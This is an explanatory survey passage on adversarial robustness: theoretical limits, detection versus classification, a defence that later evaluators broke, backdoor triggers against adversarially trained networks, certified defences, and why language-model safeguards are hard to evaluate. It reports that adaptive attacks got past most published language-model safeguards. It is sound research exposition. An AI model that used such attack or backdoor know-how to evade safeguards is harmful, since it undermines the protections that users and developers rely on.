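Finding a robust classifier may take too much computation even when one exists and the data contain enough information to identify it. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues constructed such a case in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018). In their task, an efficient algorithm can learn an accurate classifier, and a modest number of examples is enough to determine a robust one. But they proved that any algorithm that learns only from approximate averages over the data would need exponentially many such averages to find the robust classifier. Gradient descent largely works this way, because its gradients are averages over examples.

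The theorem concerns a task designed to be hard, so it shows that computation could be the obstacle to robustness, but not that it is for photographs. People can recognise slightly altered photographs, which suggests that natural images are easier than this worst case, though much of the necessary computation may have happened during evolution.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked instead how large a robust network has to be. They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change for each unit of change in its input. Suppose a network with $p$ adjustable weights fits $n$ noisy labels more closely than the noise would allow a good general rule to do. For concentrated data in $d$ dimensions, scaled so that points have a typical norm of about 1, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of the order of

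$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

A network that has just enough weights to fit the labels, with $p\approx n$, can therefore have a constant as large as $\sqrt d$. To keep it small, the network needs about $n\times d$ weights. For CIFAR-10's training set this is

$$50{,}000\times3{,}072\approx150\text{ million}$$

However, $d$ should reflect the number of directions in which the data vary. Salvatore and colleagues estimate this at about 10 or 20 for the natural images of one CIFAR-10 class. With $d=20$, the requirement falls from 150 million weights to one million, fewer than in the smallest network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained. The theorem is therefore useful for prediction only if researchers can measure the effective dimension reliably.

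Robust networks on CIFAR-10 show no clear threshold at 150 million weights. Bartoldson and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 71.59% with 79 million weights, beating an earlier network that reached 70.69% with 267 million. This doesn't refute the theorem, because these networks trained on millions of extra images and did not have to fit every label. Even with enough weights, training may settle on a fragile solution.

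### Rejecting suspicious inputs

A system could refuse to answer when an image looks suspicious, instead of trying to classify every altered image correctly. Tramèr (2021) showed in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that this is nearly as hard, because a good detector can be turned into a robust classifier.

Suppose a system accepts clean images and labels them correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every version of them within a distance of $\varepsilon$. Now let an attacker change a clean image $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$, giving $\hat x$. To classify $\hat x$, search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label. The search must succeed, because $x$ itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. Whatever image $x'$ the search finds, the distances add up to

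$$\|x'-x\|\;\le\;\|x'-\hat x\|+\|\hat x-x\|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon$$

The system accepted $x'$, so its label must be correct. A detector that works up to 8/255 therefore implies a classifier that is robust up to 4/255 with the same error rate.

The search would take far too long in practice, so the proof doesn't rule out an efficient detector without an efficient robust classifier. The proof is mainly useful for judging whether a claim is plausible. If a new detector would imply a classifier far more robust than any known one, its developers have either made a major discovery or tested it against an attack that was too weak. The second explanation is more likely, given past experience. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner got past ten published detectors with attacks designed to evade them.

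### One defence, from claim to re-evaluation

In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble everything everywhere* proposed a defence that shows a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions. The defence makes predictions from several of the network's layers and combines them with a rule meant to stop any one prediction from dominating. The aim was to make it hard for an attacker to fool every resolution and layer at once.

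They reported that, without adversarial training, the network reached a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 against AutoAttack. The CIFAR-100 result was about five percentage points above the previous best. The changes that attacks made to images also looked to people like the target class, whereas those made by attacks on ordinary networks usually look like noise. This seemed to be independent evidence that the network had learned human-like features.

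Later that year, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, re-evaluated the defence. They found that the random noise and the rule for combining predictions severely disrupted the attacker's gradients. Using standard techniques to overcome this, they lowered robust accuracy from 48% to below 15% on CIFAR-100, and from 62% to below 15% for the version they tested on CIFAR-10. The earlier attacks had not found the most harmful changes, so the meaningful-looking changes they produced were not reliable evidence of robustness.

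The original evaluation used the standard set of attacks, but the defence had two features known to weaken those attacks. An adaptive attack might have revealed the problem before publication. Fort also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Salvatore and colleagues, which describes adversarial examples as still unsolved.

### Whether one defence can stop both attacks

Adversarial training can make networks more vulnerable to backdoor attacks. Weng, Lee and Wu found in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) that these attacks succeeded more often on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones.

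This may be because adversarial training makes every image harder to classify, as Turner and colleagues did deliberately to strengthen their clean-label backdoors. The changes made to images during training hide faint natural patterns, but they are limited to 8 brightness levels, so they barely weaken a trigger that turns black pixels white. The trigger keeps about 97% of its strength and becomes one of the most reliable features in the image.

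By the same reasoning, adversarial training should help when the poison is faint. This fits the finding that it breaks the protection of unlearnable examples, whose noise is about as small as the changes made in training. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Gao and colleagues tested many combinations and found that the result depended on the type and size of the changes used in training, and that the common types worked only against certain triggers. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't be sure which changes to use.

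Randomized smoothing carries over more directly. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) randomizes the training labels instead of the pixels. The prediction is the class that the classifier would choose most often if it were retrained repeatedly with labels flipped at random. If that class wins by a large margin, an attacker who flips a limited number of labels can't change the prediction. The two kinds of smoothing share much of their mathematics, but each certificate covers only changes to what was randomized, either the training labels or the pixels of the image being classified.

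A developer could combine certificates by training separate models on shards of the data and smoothing each one, but the computation required would multiply. With 500 models and 100,000 noisy copies of each image, certifying one image would take 50 million predictions. The accuracy losses could also add up, because each model would train on less data and have to classify noisy images.

### Language models

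In research on image classifiers, anyone can check whether a change stays within a set limit, such as 8/255 per pixel, and whether the label is wrong. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that research on language models lacks such clear criteria. An attacker can send any text, so there is no natural perturbation budget. Whether an answer is harmful often depends on the context and on who is judging, so two evaluations of the same safeguard can disagree about how often it failed.

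Defences for language models are also harder to test than defences for image models. Text consists of separate tokens, so attackers can't follow a gradient in small steps as they can with pixels, and attacks written by hand often work better than automated searches. A failed automated attack is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness than it would be for an image model. Companies also change their models and safeguards without publishing the details, which makes tests hard to repeat. In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks got past twelve published safeguards for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time.

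Rando and colleagues point out that a decade of work did not solve the much simpler problem of small changes to images, and warn that another decade could pass without meaningful progress on the newer problems. They recommend that researchers separate attacks on deployed systems from studies of whether a defence works in principle. Attacks can show that a particular product is unsafe, even if nobody can define every possible failure. Studies of defences need a narrower problem with a precise definition of success, even if a real attacker would not respect its limits.
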